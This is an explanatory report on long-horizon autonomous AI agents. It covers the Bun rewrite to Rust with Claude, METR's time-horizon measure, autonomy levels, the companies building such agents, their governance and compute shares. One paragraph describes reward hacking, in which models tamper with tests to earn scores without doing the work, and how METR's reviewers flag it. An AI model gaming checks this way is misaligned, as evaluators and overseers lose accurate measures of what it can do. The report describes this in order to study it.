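# Who builds long-horizon autonomous AI systems, how frontier development is divided among companies, and who should answer for its safety

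## What long-horizon planning systems are and how their reach is measured

A long-horizon autonomous system is an AI program that works towards a goal through many dependent steps, for hours or days, with little human direction. The commercial ones connect a large language model to software that turns some of the model's text into actions, such as running a command, editing a file or opening a web page. Companies sell them for programming, browsing and office work. AI companies now also use them in-house, including for part of the work of developing their next models.

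One example of this work is the May 2026 rewrite of Bun, a widely used toolkit for running JavaScript programs. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, works at Anthropic, the AI company that bought Bun in December 2025. He wanted to move the whole program from the programming language Zig to Rust because Rust's compiler rejects many of the memory errors that kept crashing Bun. The move took 11 days with Anthropic's model Claude. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) estimates that a small team of engineers would have needed a full year to move the program's 535,496 lines.

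The goal was a Rust version that behaved like the old one. Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how each Zig pattern should map to Rust, and Claude wrote up the result as a guide. He then tested the process on three files, with one agent translating, two looking for faults and another applying the fixes. When he ran the same loop on all 1,448 files, it went wrong after about two minutes. The agents were working in the same copy of the code, and some ran commands that set aside or erased changes the others had not yet saved. Sumner had Claude rewrite the instructions to forbid those commands, and split the work across four copies of the code with 16 agents on each.

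The agents then wrote code for about two days, at a peak of some 1,300 lines a minute, but none of it compiled. Clearing roughly 1,600 compiler errors took about another 12 hours, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* In further loops, the agents ran the tests, read the failures and changed the code until the tests passed. Sumner spent most of the 11 days reading output and having Claude change the loop when he saw a problem. He reports that Anthropic's coding product, Claude Code, has used the Rust version since 17 June. Willison (2026) checked his own copy of Claude Code and found the version number of a Bun release that was not yet out.

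Sumner works for Anthropic and is describing an Anthropic model, so his account warrants some caution. The job also suited agents unusually well because it had two things most work lacks. The old program served as a complete specification, and Bun's existing test suite of a million checks, written in a third language, worked on either version.

### The terms and the parties

An agent is an AI system that chooses and carries out a series of actions, using tools, to reach a goal that someone gave it. The AI Agent Index, a survey by Leon Staufer and colleagues of 30 products at the end of 2025, uses four criteria: little human oversight, complex goals that need subgoals, direct action on the world through tools, and the ability to cope with vague instructions. A plan is the set of intermediate steps intended to reach the goal. In ordinary automation, a person writes the plan beforehand, whereas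 an agent draws up at least part of its own. Bun combined the two approaches, with Sumner fixing the order of the stages and the agents working out what to do within each one.

A language model only produces text. To act, it needs a harness, the software that gives it tools, memory and a loop to run in. In the loop described by The Decoder's *Frontier Radar #1*, the harness assembles a prompt from its rules, the user's request and the history so far. The model returns either a final answer or a request to use a tool. If it requests a tool, the harness runs it, adds the result to the prompt and queries the model again. The harness also sets limits, such as which folders the agent may change and when a person must approve its actions.

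On long jobs, the prompt grows longer than the model can take in at once. The harness then has to compress the history or have each agent leave a progress file for the next one to read. The length of job a system can handle therefore depends on the harness as well as the model.

Developers give models much of this ability through reinforcement learning, in which a model tries actions and training adjusts the model to favour those that earn more reward. The method works best where software can check the answer. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, reinforcement learning has driven gains in coding and mathematics but is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a research direction.

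Behind any one agent there may be five separate parties. Suppose an insurer has an agent that sorts claims:

- The chip owner holds the data-centre hardware on which the model trains and runs, and may rent it out.
- The model developer trains the model. A frontier developer is one whose general-purpose models are at or near the highest capability of the day.
- The agent builder puts a harness around the model and sells the result as a product.
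- The deployer is the insurer, which puts the agent to work.
- The user is the clerk who hands it a claim.

One company can fill several of these roles. In the Bun project, Anthropic developed the model, built the agent product and deployed it, and an Anthropic employee was the user. Part of this was internal use, which means running a model inside the company that trained it, before or without public release. Sumner did much of the port with a version of Claude Fable 5 that Anthropic had not yet released. With open-weight models, different parties can fill these roles, because anyone can download the trained parameters and run them. The developer may never learn who the deployer is.

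### Two kinds of planning

"Planning system" can mean two things. The older kind is a program that searches explicitly through possible futures. A chess program, for example, uses the rules to work out where each move leads, has a way of scoring positions, and works through a great many continuations before choosing a move. An engineer can print out the plan such a program is following and set how far ahead it looks. The newer kind is a language model that has learned to write plans and follow them. The Decoder describes models of late 2025, among them GPT 5.2 Thinking and Claude Opus 4.5, that draw up a plan in their written reasoning, carry it out with tools and change it as results come in. Such a model doesn't have to list alternatives and score them, and no setting fixes how many steps ahead it looks. A harness can combine the two approaches by having a model propose several continuations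 and then score them. But Claude's work on Bun used learned planning, inside loops that a person had designed.

### The time horizon

The usual measure of how long a task an AI agent can handle comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time a human expert needs to complete a task at which the model would succeed half the time.

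To get there, METR pays professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt its tasks. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the length of each task; where it has no reliable times it falls back on estimates. Then it runs the agent six times on every task and fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to the successes and failures. With task length on a logarithmic scale, the chance of success on a task of length t comes out as

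P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where h is the 50% horizon and b is the slope, meaning how sharply success falls off as tasks get longer. At t = h the value is one half, whatever the slope.

A hypothetical agent with h = 12 hours and b = 0.6 has an 80% chance of success when (t/h)^b = 0.25, so its 80% horizon is t = 12 × 0.25^(1/0.6), or about 1.19 hours (71 minutes). If the slope b were 1.2, its 80% horizon would be about 3 hours 47 minutes. The 50% horizon alone is therefore a poor guide to what one can safely leave the agent to do. The first curve gives a 99% horizon of about 20 seconds, but that figure is unreliable. METR does not report 99% horizons because measuring them would take many more tasks, and very short ones.

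An agent with an even chance of success at its horizon can still succeed or fail consistently on many individual tasks of about that length. METR examined the performance of a GPT-5 agent with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours. The agent succeeded every time on roughly a third of the tasks, failed every time on another third, and had results that varied from run to run on the rest.

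A 12-hour horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an agent can do. The most common misreading is that the agent can run for 12 hours, but agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. METR doesn't count a larger volume of work as a longer task. It treats a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, since they could be divided among many people. By that standard, the Bun port is less of a year-long task than it looks, because much of the translation was done file by file, in parallel, and Sumner did a good part of the coordination over the 11 days. The debugging afterwards, where each fix could expose the next fault, is closer to what METR means by a long task.

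### What the measure leaves out

METR's tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Because they are self-contained and a program can score them, they are also the kind of task on which reinforcement learning works best. The human completion times are those of capable newcomers, whom METR compares to new hires or freelancers. Someone who already knew the project would be quicker.

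*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update METR published in November 2026, widened the range of tasks. According to Newsroom America, it added much longer and more open-ended tasks, some of which depend on judgement. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the results useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

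Long tasks have been scarce. Most tasks in the first version of the measure took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). METR (2026) enlarged the set in January and re-estimated 14 models, and most of the new figures fell within the old margins of error. But once a model can do nearly every task in the set, the set can't show the model's upper limit. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, cites an estimate of 12 hours for one February 2026 model, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. In May, METR warned that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had.

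The human times are also uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a pseudonymous reanalysis by ErnestScribbler (2026), calculates how that uncertainty affects the results. Counting the people who tried a task and failed raises the horizons by 28–47%, and a systematic error in the human times as large as the spread between individuals would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time, meaning how long the frontier horizon takes to double, changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. The trend therefore seems much more reliable than any single point on it, though the reanalysis could not test for the bias that would arise if METR had stronger people on the harder tasks.

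Models sometimes cheat by earning the score without doing the work, for instance by tampering with the test. Researchers call this reward hacking. METR uses language models, keyword searches and its own staff to flag suspicious runs, and several people review them and correct the scores. Undetected cheating makes the measured horizon too long. If reviewers mark a cheat as a failure, the horizon may be too short, since the model might have completed the task without cheating.

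METR's chart also covers only public models. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by Zvi, quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who notes that AI companies have unreleased models more powerful than their public ones. The chart therefore probably shows an older generation of models than the ones companies use internally.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) offers a partial check on how much this matters in practice, with estimates of how often agents complete the company's real research tasks on their own. Between March and October, the rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks that would take four to eight. Success also depended heavily on the kind of work. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs and 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that serve models to customers.

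In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam treats data of this sort from OpenAI and Google as proof that benchmark horizons badly overstate what agents can do in messy real work, and says the gap is widening. He seems to be right about the current overstatement, since a success rate just under half on tasks of two to four hours is well short of a 12-hour horizon. But the hours may not be comparable, because a task that takes OpenAI's own staff three hours could take METR's newcomers much longer. Success rates on real tasks also at least doubled in seven months, so progress does not appear to have stalled.

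### Autonomy is a separate scale

A time horizon doesn't measure how much a person has to do while the agent works. Researchers use levels of autonomy to describe this. The idea goes back to Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for operating undersea equipment remotely, and the levels of driving automation are a later example. For AI agents, Feng and colleagues' *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) proposed five levels, each named after the user's role. The table follows the short definitions in the *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting companies' in-house agents by risk.

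| Level | The user is | How the work divides |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | an operator | The user directs every action |
| 2 | a collaborator | User and agent plan and act together |
| 3 | a consultant | The agent leads and asks for expertise and preferences |
| 4 | an approver | The agent asks only for permission in specified risky situations |
| 5 | an observer | The agent does everything; the user can only monitor |

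Feng and colleagues put OpenAI's browsing agent Operator at level 2, the coding agent Devin at level 4 and The AI Scientist, a system that carries out research projects, at level 5. At level 5, the user has activity logs and an emergency off switch. They also ask how to stop people at level 4 from approving things without looking.

Other scales exist, and a number on one does not mean the same thing on another. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of definitions and metrics, includes a scale that reserves the word "agent" for its top level, full autonomy. The survey also notes that most AI agents are not fully autonomous.

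A level describes an arrangement between a person and a system, so the same model can be used at several levels. The AI Agent Index rates business agents at level 1 or 2 while a customer is designing them and at 3 to 5 once they are running. Sumner's three hours on the guide were level 2 work. When the loops were running, he was closer to an approver or an observer, although he often stepped in to change them.

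Running time, autonomy and planning skill are different properties, and a system can have one without the others. A script that backs up a server every night can run unattended for years without planning anything. A chess program plans many moves ahead in a few seconds but affects nothing outside the game. A coding agent might finish in 20 minutes a task that takes a person three hours, but ask permission before every command.

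## Which organisations build them

Five American companies train general-purpose models at or near the frontier and sell agents that run on them: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). Seven Chinese developers and a few companies elsewhere, such as Mistral in France, are behind them. Most of the Chinese developers let anyone download their models. Many more companies build agents on models that someone else trained.

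The table sorts the main ones as of early December 2026, using three tests:

- Own model: does the organisation train its own leading general-purpose model?
- Long-task training: does it train that model on tasks with many dependent steps?
- Hours alone: does it sell or run agents that work for hours unattended?

Companies announce their releases, so who trains a model is easy to find out. The other two columns depend on how much each company discloses. "Probably" means the evidence is indirect, such as when a company advertises long runs but doesn't describe the training. "Open" and "closed" refer to the model's weights.

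| Organisation | Who controls it | Leading model | Main agent product | Own model | Long-task training | Hours alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *American developers* | | | | | | |
| OpenAI | A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation | GPT-6.2 Astra (closed) | Codex | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic | Its board; a trust can choose most directors | Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 (closed) | Claude Code | Yes | Probably | Yes |
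| Google DeepMind | Alphabet | Gemini 4 Carbon (closed) | Antigravity | Yes | Probably | Probably |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg, through his votes | Muse series | Muse | Yes | Unclear | Doubtful |
| SpaceXAI | SpaceX | Grok series | Cursor, through SpaceX | Yes | Unclear | Through Cursor |
| *Chinese developers* | | | | | | |
| Alibaba | Listed group | Qwen4-Max (closed) | Qwen Code | Yes | Probably | Unclear |
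| ByteDance | Private group | Seed series (mostly closed) | Trae | Yes | Probably | Unclear |
| DeepSeek | The hedge fund High-Flyer | V4 series (open) | Was hiring in June to build a harness | Yes | Yes | Unclear |
| Moonshot | Start-up led by its founder | Kimi K3 (open) | Kimi Code | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| Z.ai | Listed company | GLM-5.3 (open) | GLM Coding Plan | Yes | Probably | Probably |
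| MiniMax | Listed company | M series (mostly open) | MiniMax Agent | Yes | Probably | Unclear |
| Xiaomi | Listed electronics maker | MiMo series (open) | Unclear | Yes | Unclear | Unclear |
| *Others near the frontier* | | | | | | |
| Mistral | Private French company | Large and Medium series (partly open) | Vibe | Yes, further behind | Probably | Unclear |
| Meituan | Listed delivery platform | LongCat-2.0 | Unclear | Yes, further behind | Unclear | Unclear |
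| *Agent builders* | | | | | | |
| Cursor | SpaceX | Others' models, and Composer | Cursor | No | Yes | Yes |
| Cognition | Private start-up | Others' models, and its SWE series | Devin | No | Partly | Probably |
| Harvey | Private start-up | Others' models | Harvey | No | Unclear | Unclear |
| Apple | Listed company | Its own models and Google's Gemini | Siri AI | Partly | Unclear | No |

### OpenAI

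OpenAI's main goal for autonomous work is to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In September it announced that it had reached a smaller interim goal, an automated "research intern". Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* describes it as a system that works under human direction on clearly specified research tasks, some of which would take a skilled researcher days.

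OpenAI's researchers run coding agents, often several at once. By mid-August, the median researcher who used them was using more than $600 worth a day at the prices OpenAI charges outside customers, and the heaviest tenth of users more than $7,000. The research organisation now logs 3.1 agent-workdays for every eight hours of human labour. In June, the agents' total working time was still below the humans'.

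A workday of agent effort measures how much agents do, though, and is little evidence that they work independently. Agents rarely did high-level planning. In more than half of their successes on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, someone had to step in at least once. Calling the harder part of this work "unattended" is therefore generous, and the agents are still far from being automated researchers.

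OpenAI released its current flagship, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November with a cheaper model, Sol. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents Astra as the model for customers' hardest projects and Sol as the one for everyday work. Rojas (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*, reports that subscribers on the Plus, Pro, Enterprise and Edu plans can use both in Codex, the company's coding agent, and in ChatGPT Work, its product for professional tasks. Neither model is available in ordinary ChatGPT chat, according to a roundup of the November releases by TecAdmin, a site for programmers.

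Other companies can build on them too. In September OpenAI announced an Agents API, which lets outside developers use one or more agents at once to operate software. Shivam notes in *AI in 2026* that it includes hosted execution, meaning the agents run on OpenAI's machines. OpenAI supplies customers who use hosted execution with the model, part of the harness and the computer the agent works on.

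OpenAI also says more than its rivals about training for this kind of work. According to 9to5Mac, OpenAI said its previous flagship, GPT-6 Astra, had "targeted training for professional environments" to help it with complex tasks and multistep workflows. OpenAI also changed the Codex harness for GPT-6 Astra, adding a way to save context and retrieve it later. Previously, in long sessions, Codex summarised the history whenever the prompt filled up, and each summary could leave something out.

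The same model serves both the research aim and the product. OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra "High" for AI self-improvement on its internal scale of dangerous capabilities. It is the first model with that rating that OpenAI has released outside the company. The rating comes from the model's system card, the safety report that accompanies a release. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, quotes and criticises the card.

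### Anthropic

On 9 November, Anthropic released its flagship under two names, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which are the same underlying model (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Anyone can buy Fable, which has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations doing defensive or biomedical work can apply for Mythos, which has fewer safeguards. When Fable's safeguards flag a query, a less capable Claude model often answers instead.

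Anthropic makes the most specific claims of the five American developers about how long its agents can work. Its *Claude Fable 5.2* reports that in the company's own tests, the model carried out loosely specified engineering work for days and coordinated hundreds of subagents, sometimes more than a thousand. A subagent is an agent that does part of another agent's job. Business Today's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* reports that in one demonstration, Fable directed over 1,000 agents for eight days to produce a working prototype of an operating system, with drivers, windows, a login screen and an installer. In another, 1,000 agents took 30 hours to turn an existing proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check.

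These are the company's own showcase examples. They combine long-running work with parallel work, and METR would not count the parallel part as a longer task. The coordination is more revealing, because the model had to split an operating system into pieces and make them fit together.

*Three LLM inflection points in twelve months* (Willison, 2026) provides some outside evidence. Willison gave Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic's cheaper everyday model, a strategy game he had been making and told it to make the game much more fun. The model spent 12 hours overnight playtesting new features and rebalancing the play, and he found the result far better. This is one user's experience with one game, but it is useful because no test suite could have shown when the work was finished, whereas a million checks defined success in the Bun rewrite.

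The evidence on training is less direct. When Fable 5 came out in June, Anthropic wrote that it could work autonomously for longer than any earlier Claude model. That statement doesn't cover how the model was trained, but it would be surprising if Anthropic had achieved this without training on long tasks, which is why the table includes the word "probably".

The aim of building such systems predates the products. In an October 2024 essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that he expected powerful AI to be able to take on tasks lasting hours, days or weeks and complete them by itself, as a capable employee would.

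### Google DeepMind

Google released its Gemini 4 models in quick succession in the autumn, so it is harder than usual to say which is the flagship. Writing for Google in *Gemini 4 Carbon*, Kavukcuoglu (2026) called Carbon the company's strongest model and singled out its "long horizon capabilities". Google's *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available for developers* (2026) repeated the description on 10 November, when the company opened the model to outside programmers. Google released Neon, which costs less per task, eight days later.

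Neon then scored 61 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite of many tests, against Carbon's 60. Carbon's score comes from Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026), which also puts Fable 5.2 at 65 and GPT-6.2 Astra at 62. Neon's comes from The Free Press Journal's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Neon Mid-Tier AI Model*, which adds that Artificial Analysis considers the gain small. The table lists Carbon because Google still reserves it for its hardest, long-horizon projects.

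Google's main agent product is Antigravity, a programming platform designed around agents. In it, Neon can split a job among copies of Hydrogen, the fast everyday Gemini model, which work in parallel. *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) presents Neon as a model for complex coding and analysis, and Google says it built the model for long-running workflows that use many tools. Anthropic demonstrated the same division of labour, with a strong model directing many workers, but Google uses cheaper models as the workers. The evidence on how long such a team can work without help is weaker than for Claude, which is why the table entry includes "probably".

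Google's stated aim is broader than OpenAI's and has no comparable target date. Sundar Pichai, who runs Google and its parent Alphabet, told investors in July that the first priority for the company's own AI chips was what it needed "to compete at the frontier in terms of AGI development" (9to5Google, 2026). Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a system that can do most intellectual work about as well as people.

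### Meta and SpaceXAI

Meta and SpaceXAI train their own models, but they are harder to place as builders of long-horizon agents.

In September Meta launched a personal agent called Muse, which shares its name with the company's current models. Shivam describes it as having its own browser and virtual machine (a computer simulated in software), which it can use to send emails and book travel. Those errands take a person minutes. Having its own machine would let an agent keep working while the user does something else, but it does not show that Muse can handle a task of many hours. The product fits Meta's goal of "personal superintelligence", which Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, set out in July 2025. He described it as AI that would help each person pursue their own ends, and contrasted it with plans to automate all valuable work.

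SpaceXAI, which makes the Grok models, is aiming for something closer to the kind of automation Zuckerberg was arguing against. In August 2025 Elon Musk announced Macrohard, a project to simulate an entire software company with AI. SpaceX bought the coding-agent company Cursor in 2026, giving SpaceXAI a sister business with a much clearer record on long tasks.

### The Chinese developers

Almost all of the Chinese developers publish their models' weights under licences that let users download, modify and run the models, paying only for hardware and electricity, according to Gordon (2026) in *China’s Moonshot, Z.AI, and DeepSeek are challenging U.S. AI labs*. In July, Moonshot released Kimi K3, then the largest open model, and promised performance close to that of Fable 5. Z.ai also publishes the weights of its GLM models. *Leading AI companies*, by the research institute Epoch AI, lists the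 current one, GLM-5.3, as the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's index of cyber capabilities.

Alibaba is the main exception. Its open Qwen models are widely used, and Airbnb uses one for customer service. But Qwen4-Max, the flagship model Alibaba released on 16 November, is available only through the company's own service, according to TecAdmin. Alibaba can therefore cut off a Qwen4-Max customer, which Moonshot cannot do to someone who has downloaded K3.

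These companies have been unusually open about how they train agents. DeepSeek's December 2025 technical report on V3.2 describes generating more than 1,800 artificial environments and 85,000 prompts for reinforcement learning on tasks that need tools. Moonshot's July 2025 report on Kimi K2 describes a stage in which the model learned by acting in real and simulated environments. In the table, training is best documented for DeepSeek and Moonshot, but the evidence of agents working for days comes mainly from Anthropic, which discloses much less about its methods.

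Job advertisements provide a little more evidence. *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings* (Wu, Denain and Ho, 2026) covers openings at six developers in June, excluding Xiaomi. Five of the six were hiring for coding or coding agents. DeepSeek was looking for an "Agent Harness R&D Engineer", so it was at least planning to build its own harness.

MiniMax was the only company with no such opening. Wu and colleagues point out that about 70% of its revenue in 2024 and 2025 came from consumer products such as Talkie, a companion app. But MiniMax also builds agents, and it launched its M2 model in October 2025 specifically for coding and agent work. A company may have no opening on the day of the count because its team is already complete.

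The postings say more about what each company means to do with its models:

- DeepSeek had one sales position among 47 openings, which looks more like a research laboratory than an agent vendor.
- Z.ai was recruiting people to sell to businesses, with government bodies and state-owned firms among the targets. It earned almost three quarters of its 2025 revenue by running models on customers' own infrastructure.
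- Alibaba and ByteDance were hiring for robotics and wearable devices as well as language models. Alibaba's Qwen team also wanted someone to develop a voice agent for cars.

Z.ai's approach matters most for long-horizon agents, because an agent running on a ministry's own servers may do days of work that the model's developer never sees. Z.ai also sells the GLM Coding Plan, a subscription that lets programmers use its models inside other companies' harnesses, including Claude Code. A programmer who uses it with Claude Code assembles an agent from an American company's harness and a Chinese company's model.

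How long any of these models works unattended is harder to establish. K3 and GLM-5.3 are rated "probably" because American companies already give them real programming work. Gordon cites DoorDash, whose technology chief says the company delegates "lower-level work" to Kimi. That phrase suggests DoorDash does not give Kimi its hardest projects.

### Mistral and others near the frontier

Mistral trains its own general models and builds agents, though it has stayed some way behind the leaders. In December 2025 it released Devstral 2, an open-weight model for coding agents, and Vibe, a harness that runs the model from the command line.

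Meituan, best known in China for food delivery, trained LongCat-2.0, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters. According to Gordon, Meituan says it used only Chinese-made processors, and the model performed about as well as OpenAI's and Anthropic's releases from February. Wu and colleagues remark that companies outside the AI industry build good language models from scratch more often in China than elsewhere, so any list of companies likely to build them will miss some. Tencent, the large games and messaging company, also makes models that developers use heavily.

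### The agent builders

Cursor builds long-running agents without a frontier model of its own. In January 2026 it reported that hundreds of agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had worked on a web browser for about a week and written more than a million lines of code. Two months later it released its own coding model, Composer 2. Cursor has said that it started from Moonshot's Kimi, which it then trained further with reinforcement learning on long coding tasks. Cursor therefore passes the tests for training on long tasks and for working unattended for hours, but not the test for having its own leading model.

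Since SpaceX bought it, one corporate group has owned both the Grok models and an agent product that has relied on OpenAI's models and on a Chinese open-weight one. Anyone regulating SpaceX's agents by looking only at Grok would miss a good part of what the group sells.

Cognition makes Devin, the coding agent that Feng and colleagues placed at level 4 on their autonomy scale. The company mostly uses other developers' models but trains some of its own for software engineering, starting from open weights. It also built FrontierCode 2.0, a coding benchmark that two of its suppliers, OpenAI and Anthropic, used to advertise their November models.

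Harvey sells AI for legal work and depends on the frontier developers for its models, to which it adds legal sources, workflows and checks. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra includes an endorsement from Harvey's head of applied research. A law firm could give such a system a long document review, but that possibility is weaker evidence of long unattended work than Cursor's week-long run.

Apple belongs at the far end of the roster. The Siri AI it presented in June can find information in a user's messages, draft an email or edit a photograph, as Shivam describes. These actions span several apps and take seconds or minutes. Apple trains its own models, but it announced in January that the next generation would build on Google's Gemini. It is included here because it will put an agent of some kind in front of an enormous number of people.

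All these companies compete with their suppliers. OpenAI sells Codex and Anthropic sells Claude Code to the same programmers that Cursor and Cognition want as customers. Using open-weight models lets a company avoid relying on a competitor, which is presumably part of the reason Cursor started from Kimi.

### Who decides

A company's legal form determines who can order it to stop. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, its operating business became a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation appoints the corporation's board and can remove directors, although it held only about 26% of the shares at the time of the restructuring, slightly less than Microsoft's 27%. A safety committee of the Foundation can halt a release, a condition OpenAI accepted in its agreement with the attorney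 general of Delaware, where it is incorporated.

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, can choose a majority of its directors. Both arrangements give someone other than the investors the formal power to put safety ahead of profit. It is unclear how they would use that power against a determined management, and neither structure governs what an agent builder does with a model after buying access to it.

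Google DeepMind is a division of Alphabet and has no such separate authority above it. Pichai's remarks about chips show that Alphabet makes the important decisions, because he was describing how it divides scarce chips between DeepMind's models and paying cloud customers. At Meta, Zuckerberg's special class of shares gives him a majority of the votes. SpaceXAI answers to SpaceX, which Musk runs.

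The same distinction applies in China. Moonshot's management can set its own product strategy. The Qwen and Seed teams work inside Alibaba and ByteDance, and Wu and colleagues note that the parent companies may make the teams' sales and marketing decisions. High-Flyer funds DeepSeek, which may explain how DeepSeek can manage with so little selling. Z.ai and MiniMax have had public shareholders since they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026.

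Governments can overrule any of these developers, at least where the weights are closed. Three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 in June, the United States placed it under export controls. Gordon says the controls briefly cut off some users abroad and foreign nationals, while Willison says they "effectively banned the model" until 1 July. Within days, Z.ai announced GLM-5.2 and argued that access to frontier AI should not depend on rules that can change at any time. It is now trying to attract governments that want models they can run on their own hardware.

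## How computing power, revenue and capability are divided

It is hard to say how concentrated the AI industry is, because the companies that own the chips, use the chips and earn the money overlap only in part. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little hardware and rent most of what they use from other companies, some of which compete with them. Z.ai's customers can run its models on their own hardware. The answer also depends on when one asks, because very few developers have a new capability on the day it appears, and many more have it within a year.

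### Computing power in use

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives the fullest public estimates of who uses the world's AI computing power, or compute. The estimates cover the five American frontier developers at the end of 2025 and include the chips each used for research, training and serving customers. Epoch AI measures compute in H100-equivalents, dividing each chip's specified 8-bit operations per second by those of Nvidia's H100. The unit is approximate because a chip's usefulness in practice depends on the job.

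| Developer | Median estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% range | Share of the five | Share squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 28.4% | 809 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 25.8% | 668 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 19.4% | 377 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 16.3% | 264 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 10.0% | 101 |

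The evidence behind these rows varies a lot in quality. OpenAI is the only one of the five to have disclosed its capacity over several years. It gave the figures as electrical power, with 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) converts these figures into chip numbers by dividing the power by what each type of server draws. It assumes that the chips OpenAI added each year match the mix Nvidia was selling, and that sold chips take between 1.5 and six months to start running. A second method, based on OpenAI's reported 2025 cloud bill of $16.3 billion and the hourly price of renting chips, gives 1.64 million, which is close to the first method's result.

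Anthropic's row rests mainly on an OpenAI memo to investors, which put Anthropic at 1.4 gigawatts. Epoch AI widens the range because OpenAI is not a neutral source on a rival. The memo implies that Anthropic had about three-quarters as much power as OpenAI, but its reported cloud bill in 2025 was only 42% of OpenAI's, which suggests a lower figure. On the other hand, Epoch AI counts about 470,000 H100-equivalents at a single Indiana campus that Amazon built for Anthropic, and Anthropic rents many more chips elsewhere. A total above a million H100-equivalents therefore seems reasonable.

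The ranges for Google DeepMind and Meta are wide because outsiders don't know how Google and Meta divide their chips among frontier models, advertising systems and, in Google's case, cloud customers. OpenAI's range lies inside DeepMind's, so it is unclear which of the two had more computing power. SpaceXAI's computing power is easier to estimate because most of its chips were in two data centres in Memphis.

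These figures are also a year old, which is a long time in this industry. According to Epoch AI, Broadcom shipped Google-designed AI chips with the combined capacity of two million H100s in the third quarter of 2026 alone. That is more than the estimated capacity of OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025.

### What a concentration index shows

Competition authorities often measure how concentrated a market is with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index. They square each company's percentage share and add up the results, so a monopoly scores 10,000 and a market of many tiny firms scores close to zero. The five developers score about 2,220, which is the sum of the last column. In their 2023 merger guidelines, the US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission call a market with a score above 1,800 highly concentrated.

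That comparison is almost uninformative, though, because five companies with exactly equal shares would score 2,000, so any group of five is above the threshold. The index is only 220 points above that minimum, which means the five are fairly evenly matched. Even if DeepMind's true figure were at the top of its range and the other four at their medians, the index would rise only to about 2,450. The choice of companies affects the index much more than errors in the estimates do.

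It also leaves out most of the world's compute. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. If chips take a quarter to install, about 16 million were running, and the median estimates for the five developers add up to 38% of that. If installation takes two quarters, about 12 million were running, and the five had roughly half. Epoch AI thinks they probably used less than half. As shares of 16 million, their holdings contribute only about 325 points to a worldwide index.

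Smaller model developers and people running open-weight models use some of the remaining computing power, as do image generators, biology and robotics models, and the systems that choose what appears in an Instagram feed. A competition lawyer would object that a feed-ranking system is no substitute for a coding agent, which seems right in a dispute about prices. The objection is weaker if the question is who could train a frontier model next year, because owners can move chips from one use to another. Meta made frontier AI a much higher priority in late 2025, and Epoch AI thinks Meta may have shifted more of its computing power to it as well.

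### Who owns the chips and who rents them

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone owned about a quarter of the total, or about five million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Of these companies, only Google and Meta are also among the five developers in the first table. Amazon and Microsoft have their own model teams, but Epoch AI doesn't know how much compute those teams get.

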